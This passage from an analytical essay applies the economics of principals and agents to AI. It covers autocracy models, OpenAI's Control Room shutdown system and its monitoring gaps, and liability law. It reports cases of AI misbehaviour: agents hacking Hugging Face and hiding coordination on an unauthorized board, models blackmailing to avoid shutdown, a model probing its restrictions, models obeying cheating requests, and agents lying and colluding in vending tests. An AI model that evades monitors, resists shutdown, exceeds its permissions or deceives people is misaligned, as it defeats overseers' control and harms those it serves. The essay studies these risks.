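The vizier in the 2011 model helps someone else take power, while Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja consider a vizier who wants to become the ruler. An early version of their work, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* (Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo 2025), points out that economists who study organizations have always taken for granted who the principal is. That is reasonable for a hotel, because the police would step in if a manager threw out the owner. Without a strong third party to back the principal, the agent may be able to take over. Taking over may even be the agent's only way to leave the job, if the ruler would treat a resignation as treason.

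Their later version, "A Relational Theory of Autocracy", appears in the program of a January 2026 conference session (American Economic Association, *Models of Autocracy*, 2026). Abler agents bring a ruler more wealth but are also more of a threat. They have more to gain from a coup, too, because they would be better at stopping the next one.

The best choice of agent then depends on the ruler. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* illustrates this with three dictators. Idi Amin had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule and often served as his own minister of defense. A bumbling ruler with a lot to lose does best alone, because the share of the spoils needed to keep a deputy loyal would be worth more than the deputy's help. Rulers who do appoint a deputy usually choose someone of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Kemal Atatürk could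 rely on the gifted İsmet İnönü because Atatürk was extremely able himself, though he was also lucky that such a person was available.

Shih and colleagues disagree with part of this, because an incompetent deputy can also bring down a ruler. In their model, the ruler and the deputy have different skills, and sometimes a crisis arises that only the deputy's kind of skill can resolve. A severe crisis destroys the regime unless the deputy is highly skilled. Rulers who face such crises and can purge their deputies always prefer a competent one. Saddam Hussein put incompetent loyalists in crucial positions, and his government and army collapsed within three weeks of the 2003 invasion.

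In this model, the danger builds slowly. Each crisis the deputy resolves brings the deputy more followers, more control over parts of the state and more knowledge of the ruler's weaknesses. After enough successes in a row, the deputy could win a fight against the ruler, but may still hold back because the next crisis might require the ruler's skills. Regimes can therefore stay stable even with weak institutions, as long as the ruler and deputy need each other.

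These models qualify Hanson's claim that economists haven't found smarter agents to be worse, all else equal. When an agent can take its principal's place, greater ability helps it do its job but also helps it replace the principal. Whether a ruler gains on balance from a more able agent depends partly on the ruler's own ability, which in a twelve-year-old monarch is surely closer to Amin's than to Atatürk's.

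However, the relational theory doesn't predict that delegation will ruin people. In its model, rulers can see how able a candidate is and can decline to appoint anyone, so a weak ruler mostly loses help that would have been too dangerous to accept. People don't have that protection if they can't judge how able an AI is, or if they have to delegate because their competitors already have.

Mutual need is also a weaker safeguard with AI than it looks. AI systems currently depend on people to make chips, supply electricity and do repairs, which gives a capable and hostile system a reason to wait before acting against them. But companies are working hard to automate more of this work, and that reason weakens as they succeed.

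### How quickly a developer can stop an AI

An AI that runs in its developer's own data center is far easier to remove than a vizier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training runs, tests and data processing.

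A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), sets out the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's ID to Control Room. When that job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

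That default is a big improvement on ordinary dismissal. An owner has to decide to fire a manager, so an entrenched manager benefits from every delay. A model under Control Room can continue only while it has permission, like a manager whose key stops working every morning until the owner renews it. The developer also owes the model no severance pay and can replace it with another model the same day.

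Thirty-five seconds is short even for a fast optimizer, but it is counted only from when a person or monitoring program decides to intervene. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, the agents used their unauthorized message board for about a week. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not seem to know about the board or the hacking. The company told reporters that it had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. A faster off switch would have made little difference while nobody knew what the agents were doing. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, which now escalates possible problems automatically.

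Control Room's reach is also limited. According to 凤凰网, it covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the models that customers use have separate emergency arrangements. Halting a model's output doesn't reverse a payment the model has made or stop an ordinary program it has already started. Control Room also can't stop a copy running on somebody else's computers.

An AI satisficer that builds a successor may have no system for stopping it. It could probably write one, but like the paperclip machine with its runaway helper, it has no obvious reason to do so, especially if interrupting the successor would put the target at risk.

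### Would an AI try to keep its job?

Managers fear dismissal because they have mortgages, reputations and plans. AI agents have none of these, and some seem not to mind stopping. During the July incident, some agents deliberately ended their own attempts to let others learn more, so threatening to end those attempts would have done little to deter them.

This indifference removes one of the two benefits of being able to dismiss an agent, but it may also make an AI safer than a manager in one respect. The managers in Shleifer and Vishny's model entrench themselves because they want to keep collecting pay and perks. An AI that has no interest in either lacks the usual motive to make itself irreplaceable.

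An AI might have a different motive for resisting dismissal, though. It can't finish its task if it is switched off, so it may resist even if it attaches no value to its own existence. A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove this motive. A machine with a target of nine paperclips would have a reason to resist until it finished the ninth, and perhaps afterwards if it were still trying to be more certain of the count.

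Early tests found resistance to shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and some other developers' models did so nearly as often. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and Anthropic said it had not seen such behavior in real use. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

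OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model trained to work on a task for a long time. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, earlier systems tended to stop when they hit a restriction, whereas this one kept probing its surroundings. The same persistence had helped it disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

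An agent that treats restrictions as problems to solve may come to treat a shutdown order the same way, though probing a barrier is different from resisting replacement. OpenAI, however, was able to withdraw the model and respond to its failures in ways few owners could with a troublesome manager. It halted access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened the model's alignment over long tasks and rebuilt parts of the monitoring, then brought the model back for restricted use.

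The vizier model is a reason not to infer too much from such successes. In that example, viziers who are right 60% or 70% of the time never betray the ruler because they would probably pick a losing plot, not because they are loyal. Watching them for years would reveal nothing about what a vizier who is right 95% of the time would do. Similarly, an AI might accept shutdown because it has no objection or because it expects resistance to fail. Developers can retrain an AI that resists and fails, but, like a ruler punishing a vizier, they can do so only while they are still in charge.

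Making defeat less harmful to the loser may help prevent a power struggle. Shih and colleagues find that rulers and deputies have less reason to fight if the loser can count on decent treatment, and they suggest that Deng Xiaoping's generous pensions for ousted officials helped keep Chinese politics stable. Anthropic tried something similar in November 2025, when it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models after retiring them. One of its stated reasons was that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The promise can only influence a model that has its own survival as a goal, so it would not stop a model from resisting replacement in order to finish its task.

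### When the replacement is no better

People can entrench an AI that has done nothing to entrench itself. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some of whom had grown attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It didn't retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. The model need not have planned this. Its users' affection made it harder to replace, just as the conference wing made the hotel manager harder to replace.

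A business can have the same difficulty without any affection. If it has built its instructions, software and checks around one supplier's model, much of that work may be less useful with another. The hotel's owner might also hesitate to switch off the room-pricing system in the middle of the high season. AI could weaken some forms of entrenchment, though. The secretary with the baffling files is protected only because a newcomer would need months to understand them, and another AI might need only an hour. Dependence on a supplier is harder to escape if only one or two companies sell a model that is good enough.

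Replacing a model may also help less than replacing a manager. If one hotel manager in twenty is a thief, an owner who fires a thief and hires at random has a 95% chance of getting an honest successor. If a model steals because of something in its training, a fresh copy will probably steal too in the same situation. A newer model from the same developer may be better, but it may also have learned from similar data by similar methods, so the owner can't assume its faults are independent of the old one's.

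OpenAI changed its long-running model before letting staff use it again because restarting the same model would have brought back the same failures. Firing a bad manager often solves an owner's problem, whereas stopping a bad model mostly gives the developer time to find out what went wrong. But the developer can put a working repair into every copy at once, while an owner cannot reform every manager in the business by correcting one.

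## Which legal constraints on managers reach an AI agent?

An owner can fire a dishonest manager. Courts can also take the manager's savings, career and freedom, even after the owner has lost control of the business. An AI agent has none of these, so courts mostly have to influence it through the people who build and use it.

### What a manager owes the owner

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes American law on acting for someone else. The legal scholar Noam Kolt uses it in *Governing AI Agents* to work out what people might require of AI. Under the *Restatement*, a hotel manager must follow the owner's lawful instructions, interpret them as the owner would reasonably want, and pass on facts the owner would want to know. The duty of loyalty forbids the manager to take a commission from the laundry supplier, help the other side in a deal, run a rival hotel or use the guest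 list for private purposes. The duty of care requires the skill and diligence that such managers normally show, and more if the manager has special expertise.

An employment agreement is an incomplete contract, meaning that it doesn't say what to do in every situation. The duty of loyalty partly makes up for the owner not knowing everything the manager could do, because it covers forms of cheating that the owner never thought to prohibit.

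A manager who breaks these duties may have to pay damages, and prosecutors can bring charges for fraud or theft. British courts can ban people from running companies for up to 15 years, and American courts can bar those who commit securities fraud from being officers or directors of public companies. Criminal law also protects outsiders from the owner, because a manager who could go to prison has a strong reason to refuse an illegal order.

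### How much fraud gets through

Legal penalties deter people less if they expect to get away with breaking the law, and many do get away with it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many by studying what happened after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen, and all of them had to find new auditors while journalists and investors searched their accounts for other scandals.

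Suppose Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. The usual chance of detection is then

share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen's clients caught

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Managers didn't know the scrutiny was coming, so it couldn't have deterred them.

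| Type of misconduct | Companies later caught, average year | Usual chance of detection | True rate at that chance | True rate at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors detected | 0.8% | 29% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 13.5% | 34% | 40% | 41% |
| Accounting cases brought by the securities regulator | 2.6% | 52% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 3.4% | 47% | 7.2% | 10.2% |

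Their best estimate of the chance of detection is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). This estimate combines the first two rows, because new auditors are good at finding false accounts but may easily miss something like secret price-fixing. Applying it to the shareholder lawsuits gives their main result, that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

The evidence supports the assumption that Andersen's clients were typical fairly well. On eight measures of misconduct before the collapse, they were no more likely than other companies to be cheating, and the difference in detection largely disappeared after 2003. If the extra scrutiny missed some fraud, the true rate is higher. But the estimate for fraud that auditors detected rests on only 21 cases, and the main result would be about 7% if it used the lawsuits' own detection rate. The fraud in these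 lawsuits is alleged, because the companies settled before any court ruled on intent. The data cover 1998 to 2005, so they mostly describe companies before the stricter 2002 accounting law could have had much effect.

Dyck and colleagues then used earlier research to estimate the cost. A detected fraud costs a company about 25% of its share value, almost entirely through lost reputation, and an undetected one costs about 11%. Across all large companies, fraud destroys an average of about 1.6% of share value a year. If our hotel owner's $2 million investment lost value at the same rate, the owner would lose $32,000 a year, a painful but survivable loss compared with the $100,000 return the owner wants.

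Owners therefore do tolerably well under laws that miss about two-thirds of fraud. The threat of prison might be deterring the worst schemes, or something other than law might be keeping fraud small. We can't tell which from these figures, because they leave out the frauds that managers were too frightened to try.

### What changes when the agent is an AI

The *Restatement* applies only to agents that are legal persons, such as people and companies, so an AI isn't an agent under it. Kolt treats the old rules as a source of ideas for designing and regulating AI, and some of them fit surprisingly well.

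A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. The agent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI satisficer that followed the consent rule would have to ask before building a maximizer, however easy that might be. This would block the handover Armstrong worried about, provided the owner understood the request well enough to refuse it.

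Loyalty may even be easier to get from an AI in one respect. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, while self-interest is the main reason human agents betray the people they work for. An AI that doesn't want money has no reason to take a cut from the laundry supplier. But it might serve its developer at the owner's expense, for example by using the hotel's guest records to train new models.

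Disclosure is harder to assess because nobody can reliably establish what an AI "knows", which makes it difficult to prove that it withheld something. But developers can make an AI record everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that they could never run on a manager.

Penalties are the legal constraint on managers that fits AI agents worst. Developers could try to make an AI value money and freedom so that fines and prison would deter it. But caring about its own money would give the AI a conflict of interest with its owner, and caring about its freedom would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Kolt also points out that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, which the threat of punishment wouldn't fix.

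### Who pays for the damage

Since victims can't collect from an AI, they have to sue its developer, the business that deploys it or the person who uses it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes several ways to do this under American law.

If a court treats the AI as a product, its maker can be strictly liable for a defect, which means liable however careful the maker was. If a court treats it as a service, the victim usually has to show negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A hotel owner might be negligent in choosing an unsuitable AI or in failing to supervise it. When the AI itself chooses other AIs for parts of the job, Gabison and Xian expect courts to focus on supervision. Under vicarious liability, an employer can also be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without being at fault, and courts might extend this rule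 to AI.

Gabison and Xian think AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, which favors negligence and vicarious liability. The case for strict liability is that the developer can often prevent an accident most cheaply, while the hotel owner may be unable to spot or repair a defect. Developers reply that they can't predict how each customer will use their systems. Gabison and Xian therefore want lawmakers to settle the basic rules and let developers and customers divide the remaining risk by contract.

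Copying the rules for human agents too closely could lead businesses to supervise their AI less to reduce their liability, because an employer's liability depends partly on how much control it has. Kolt would instead assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it.

Even then, the party at fault may not have enough money to pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People and firms that cause more harm than they can pay for take too little care because they ignore the part of the harm that exceeds their assets.

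For example, suppose an AI that controls a hotel's heating has a 5% chance of starting a fire that does $10 million of damage to the neighbors. A $200,000 safety system would cut the chance to 1%, preventing $400,000 of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But an owner with only $2 million can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the system saves this owner 4% of $2 million, or $80,000, so the owner doesn't buy it. Under negligence, an owner who buys the system owes nothing if a fire breaks out anyway, so the saving rises to 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, which is still less than the system costs.

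| Rule | Owner's saving from the safety system | Assets at which the owner would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 4% of assets | More than $5 million |
| Negligence | 5% of assets | More than $4 million |

These invented figures illustrate why it matters whom victims can sue. A developer with billions of dollars would pay for the system under either rule. Governments can also require businesses to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. An insurer that can check for the safety system will charge less to owners who have it, though one that can't may leave owners with even less reason to be careful.

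Human managers are often judgment-proof too, since few could pay for a hotel they burned down. That is one reason to make employers liable. An AI with no assets is the extreme case, but liability still gives its employer a reason to choose, test and supervise it carefully, even if the AI fears nothing. However, this protects only against dangers the employer can anticipate, so an employer who doesn't know which actions the agent can take is again the least protected.

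An AI successor that keeps running after its owner dies or goes bankrupt may leave no principal to sue. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who compares abandoned AI agents to satellites that people launched and then forgot.

### The law in late 2026

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm at all, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

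Some American states have also ruled out treating AI as a legal person, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. The European Union's revised product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring the directive into national law.

California's lawsuit over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tests how far existing law extends. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack. The state sued on November 16 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking civil penalties and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The defendants include OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company, but none of the hundreds of agents that carried out the attack.

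The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability matters because negligence generally covers only foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI, whose behavior is often unpredictable. But each incident makes it harder for a developer to claim that the next one was unforeseeable, and California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

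No court has yet decided these allegations, but the case already illustrates how outsiders struggle to find out what happened with AI, as they do with corporate fraud. An AI's detailed records help a court only if the court can get them, and California accuses OpenAI of responding to its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

Florida sued OpenAI in June over the risks of ChatGPT, especially to children. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, so the court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The state is also suing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and its Attorney General's Office accuses him and the company of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. If such claims succeed, the person in charge of an AI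 developer will have something to lose, even though the AI itself does not.

### Building an AI that obeys the law

Even when the defendant is rich and careful, liability doesn't replace a manager's own fear of punishment. A manager may refuse to falsify the accounts for fear of prison, but a perfectly loyal AI without that fear might do it as soon as the owner asks.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues use "AI henchman" for an AI agent that would break the law on its principal's orders. They propose that developers build AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their principals order it. The law would place duties on these agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially concerned about governments, because officials who refuse illegal orders are an important protection against tyranny, and replacing those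 officials with obedient AI would remove that protection.

Many laws depend on what someone intended or knew, and it isn't clear how to apply these ideas to an AI. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggest judging AI by objective standards instead, such as whether a reasonable person would have acted the same way. Laws are also often vague, differ between countries and may be unjust. An AI could be useless if it refused every technically illegal act, but it would be harder to trust if it made its own exceptions.

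A more serious problem is that the law would become another proxy. Legislators wrote most laws with human abilities in mind and never had to ban things no person could do. A powerful optimizer might find harmful plans that are legal, just as it might find harmful ways to raise profit. It could also lobby to change the law. A law-following satisficer would need to pass the same restriction to any helper it built, or the helper could break the law on its behalf.

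The proposal also assumes developers can make an AI care about obeying the law. That may be easier than making it care about everything its owner wants, since laws are public and courts have explained in detail how to apply them. If developers succeeded, the AI would improve on the human record by obeying the law even when it expected to get away with breaking it.

### Giving an AI something to lose

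Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein take almost the opposite approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider a powerful future AI whose goals conflict with people's. Under current law, its owners can switch it off or alter it whenever they like. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who realize this have a reason to attack before it does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people and the AI each get 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

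Salib and Goldstein would give such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. People and AIs could then trade, and both would lose future trade if they fought. If this trade were worth 4 to each side, each would get 7 from peace and still only 5 from attacking a peaceful rival. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to fight, getting 1 instead of 0. Rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because each side must still trust the other not to attack.

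Trade also deters an AI from fighting only while the AI gains more from trade than it could seize. A much more capable AI might gain less from dealing with people and have a better chance of winning a fight. Rights could make the imbalance worse by letting AIs become rich, which is how Christiano feared they might come to compete with people. Rights would also create the conflict of interest that Kolt warns about.

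The proposal is also less suited to satisficers than to AIs with large or lasting ambitions. An AI that wants only nine paperclips has little use for decades of trade, so the threat of losing that trade may not deter it much.

A narrower law that required each AI to have its own fund for damages might still help victims, because they could collect from the fund even if the AI didn't care about the money. But owners might put in a small sum and claim that they owed nothing more, which would recreate the judgment-proof problem. Requiring a large fund, or keeping the owner liable as well, would prevent this.

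### Harm that courts cannot repair

Damages require a surviving victim, a defendant who can pay and a court that can make them pay. If an AI overcharges hotel guests, a court can order refunds. If it starts a fire that causes $10 million in damage, victims may recover only part of their losses, but the court can still seize the owner's assets and stop other hotels from using the same system. If an AI kills millions of people or helps someone overthrow the government, there may be nobody left to sue or no independent court to hear the case. Legal penalties therefore give an agent no reason to hold back if it can disable the courts first.

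Enron's managers ruined their company, but they could not have destroyed the courts that later tried them. The same is true of almost every hired manager in the corporate record. That record therefore provides useful evidence about harm that courts can punish and repair, but very little about harm that would put an agent beyond the courts' power.

Rules that apply before anything goes wrong are better suited to harm on that scale. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has an advantage over liability when those who cause harm couldn't pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both can be true of an AI catastrophe. Regulators could require tests, secure facilities or a license before a developer trains or releases a powerful system, although they would need to know which precautions work.

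The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts also act early by awarding extra damages when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one. Suppose a careless way of testing AI has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million, and to make the developer take it into account, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages for each small accident. Judges would find the one-in-a-million figure very hard to estimate. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be a hundred times the compensation.

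A court can grant an injunction without estimating the cost of a catastrophe. If California wins one against OpenAI, the order could change how the company tests its models before a more capable system escapes.

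## What do social norms supply that the instructions leave out?

Very few of the possible disputes between owners and managers reach court. Even if the job description mentions neither situation, a manager who finds a guest's wallet hands it in, and a manager who smells smoke calls the fire department before checking the budget. Managers learn most of these norms from other people, long before they meet the owner.

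### Why every instruction leaves something out

If an owner could state what the manager would earn for every action in every situation, the manager could not profit by disappointing the owner. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and in practice nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons from several decades of economics and law. People can't foresee every situation, and writing down even the ones they do foresee takes time. Some things that matter, such as whether a receptionist is friendly, are hard to describe or to prove in court. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate then or let a judge decide.

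Even a contract that looks finished is usually incomplete. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Both sides would probably accept that the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas and that the farmer needn't deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, even though the agreement mentions neither possibility.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same is true of a reward function, the rule that scores what an AI does. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such gaps routine and largely unavoidable, even for careful designers. The hotel owner's "10% of profit" has the same kind of gap, since it leaves out the guests, the building and the neighbors.

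One partial remedy is to reward the measurable part of a job less strongly. When a repair shop pays mechanics for each completed repair, some mislead customers about what needs fixing, because the shop can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis. For much the same reason, economists have argued for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores. This remedy especially suits an owner who wants only 5%, because a salaried manager may earn the owner less profit but has less reason to neglect everything else. But a salaried manager keeps working partly out of pride and custom, so this remedy relies on norms too.

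### A vase in the way

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main example from a 2016 paper on AI accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box it delivers. Later, a vase of water appears in its path. The robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either.

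Suppose the job lasts an hour and pays $1 a box. A mover can move 60 boxes by going straight through the vase or 55 by going around it, so under the written terms she earns an extra $5 by breaking it. But she also expects that if she breaks it, the owner will deduct $80, the moving company will stop calling her, and she will feel guilty. Any one of these probably outweighs the extra $5, so she does better under the full contract, which includes these implied terms, by going around the vase. The robot compares only 60 boxes with 55.

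If the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed, the mover would knock over the vase rather than go around it, and most people would approve. But if the patients believed that the vase was sacred and that breaking it would hinder their recovery, she might go around it after all. No list of rules about vases could cover every such case, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't propose writing a community's norms into an AI. They conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need norms from outside the reward designers write for a particular job, and that an AI will have to work out those norms as people do.

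To use social norms to fill gaps in its instructions, an AI would have to predict whether people would condemn an act in the circumstances and treat the expected condemnation as a reason not to act. People develop both abilities early. Very young children object when somebody breaks the rules of a game they have just learned, and between the ages of two and three they come to understand that a rule can apply in one setting and not in another. Adults can feel guilty even if nobody finds out, which Adam Smith described as seeing your own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator".

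Fines and lost work are hard to apply to an AI, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building in something like guilt, a penalty for acts the AI expects people to judge wrong. If this worked, an AI could be more dependable than the mover, because it would go around the vase even in an empty building at night, when some movers might not bother.

The community's judgment also matters, and it may differ from the owner's. A hotel owner might not mind a loud bar at 3 a.m., but the neighbors would, and a considerate manager turns the music down without asking.

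### Language models already know about vases

When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, most AI agents had no way to learn what people think about broken vases. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of human writing, much of which describes, teaches or argues about norms. If you ask a current model to plan how to clear a room, you can usually expect it to protect the vase without being told to. This is a strong objection to using the box-moving robot as a picture of today's AI.

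Some developers now count on models to fill such gaps. In the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI replaced much of the detailed guidance on style with five broad values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI treats an instruction as normally the best evidence of what someone wants, and expects the model to serve what the person values within limits that OpenAI sets. It reasons that more capable models will have to use judgment in situations that the instructions don't cover.

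Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at this. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its public version's safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

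Serving a principal's intent works best when the principal wants more than the instructions include, as the hotel owner does. An AI satisficer whose only goal is to reach a number may have no further intentions for a helper to discover. A helper that served it faithfully would still break the vase, but one that also cared how people would judge it might not. So when the principal is a machine, norms from outside are more useful than faithfulness to the principal.

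Knowing a norm is also different from being motivated to follow it. A con artist, for example, has to understand well what honest people expect. A model that can explain why price-fixing is wrong knows the norm, which is the first ability Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, but only its behavior can show whether it has the second, being motivated to follow the norm.

### When people ask an AI to cheat

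Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do and whether the machines do it. In the basic task, a participant privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so participants could earn a little more by lying. The sums were tiny, but earlier research found that cheating in this task predicts behavior such as dodging train and bus fares.

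The first experiment had 597 participants. Some reported their own rolls, and others had a machine report for them, giving it instructions in one of three ways. A second experiment, with 801 participants, made delegation optional and had almost the same results.

| How participants reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
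| Chose a set of examples to train the machine on | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants could turn the dial towards profit without typing "report a 6 when I roll a 2". Köbis and colleagues think vague goals make cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as asking for it. The hotel owner's instruction is similar. An owner who would never write "put off the repairs and hide it from me" may happily offer 10% of profit, which can have the same result. People's discomfort with cheating is therefore less of a safeguard when they can simply give the machine a goal.

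The next experiments compared human and machine agents. In one, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others acted as the human agents and were paid for following the instructions they received. The machine agents were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

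The agents' responses differed much more. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task in which participants reported their earnings, and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross as tax. On this task, the models complied with about 60% of the fully dishonest requests, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting a die roll. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money.

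A reminder could change the models' behavior, but a general one about fairness and integrity did less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of each user's message. A norm isn't filling the gap in the instructions if someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and prohibit it by name.

All four models are well out of date, so we can't infer from the experiments how often current ones would comply. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the reminders, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained later models more strongly to please users.

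Owners may also choose dishonest agents. In another experiment, people could pick an agent after seeing its past reports, and they preferred dishonest ones. They were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A developer who sells an honest AI could therefore lose some customers to one who doesn't.

### What AI shopkeepers did for money

An agent may cheat without being asked to, so tests in which AI runs a business are closer to the hotel owner's situation. These tests have produced almost opposite failures.

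In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran small shops in the company's offices and was often too generous. Anthropic and the AI-testing company Andon Labs gave it an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to improve discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. A norm of kindness was influencing both agents at the owner's expense. Anthropic suspected that training the models to be helpful had made them run the business like a friend who wants to be nice.

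The agents also didn't know some rules. Cash nearly agreed to buy onions for a customer in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. The shopkeeper offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. Both backed down when somebody explained the problem, so these mistakes came more from ignorance than from unwillingness to comply.

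Andon Labs also runs a harsher, simulated test called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make money, while suppliers try to overcharge it and unhappy customers demand refunds. The instructions name the final bank balance as the only measure of success. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) compares the results of three new models with those of two earlier ones.

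| Model | Average final balance when playing alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, made a policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
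| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

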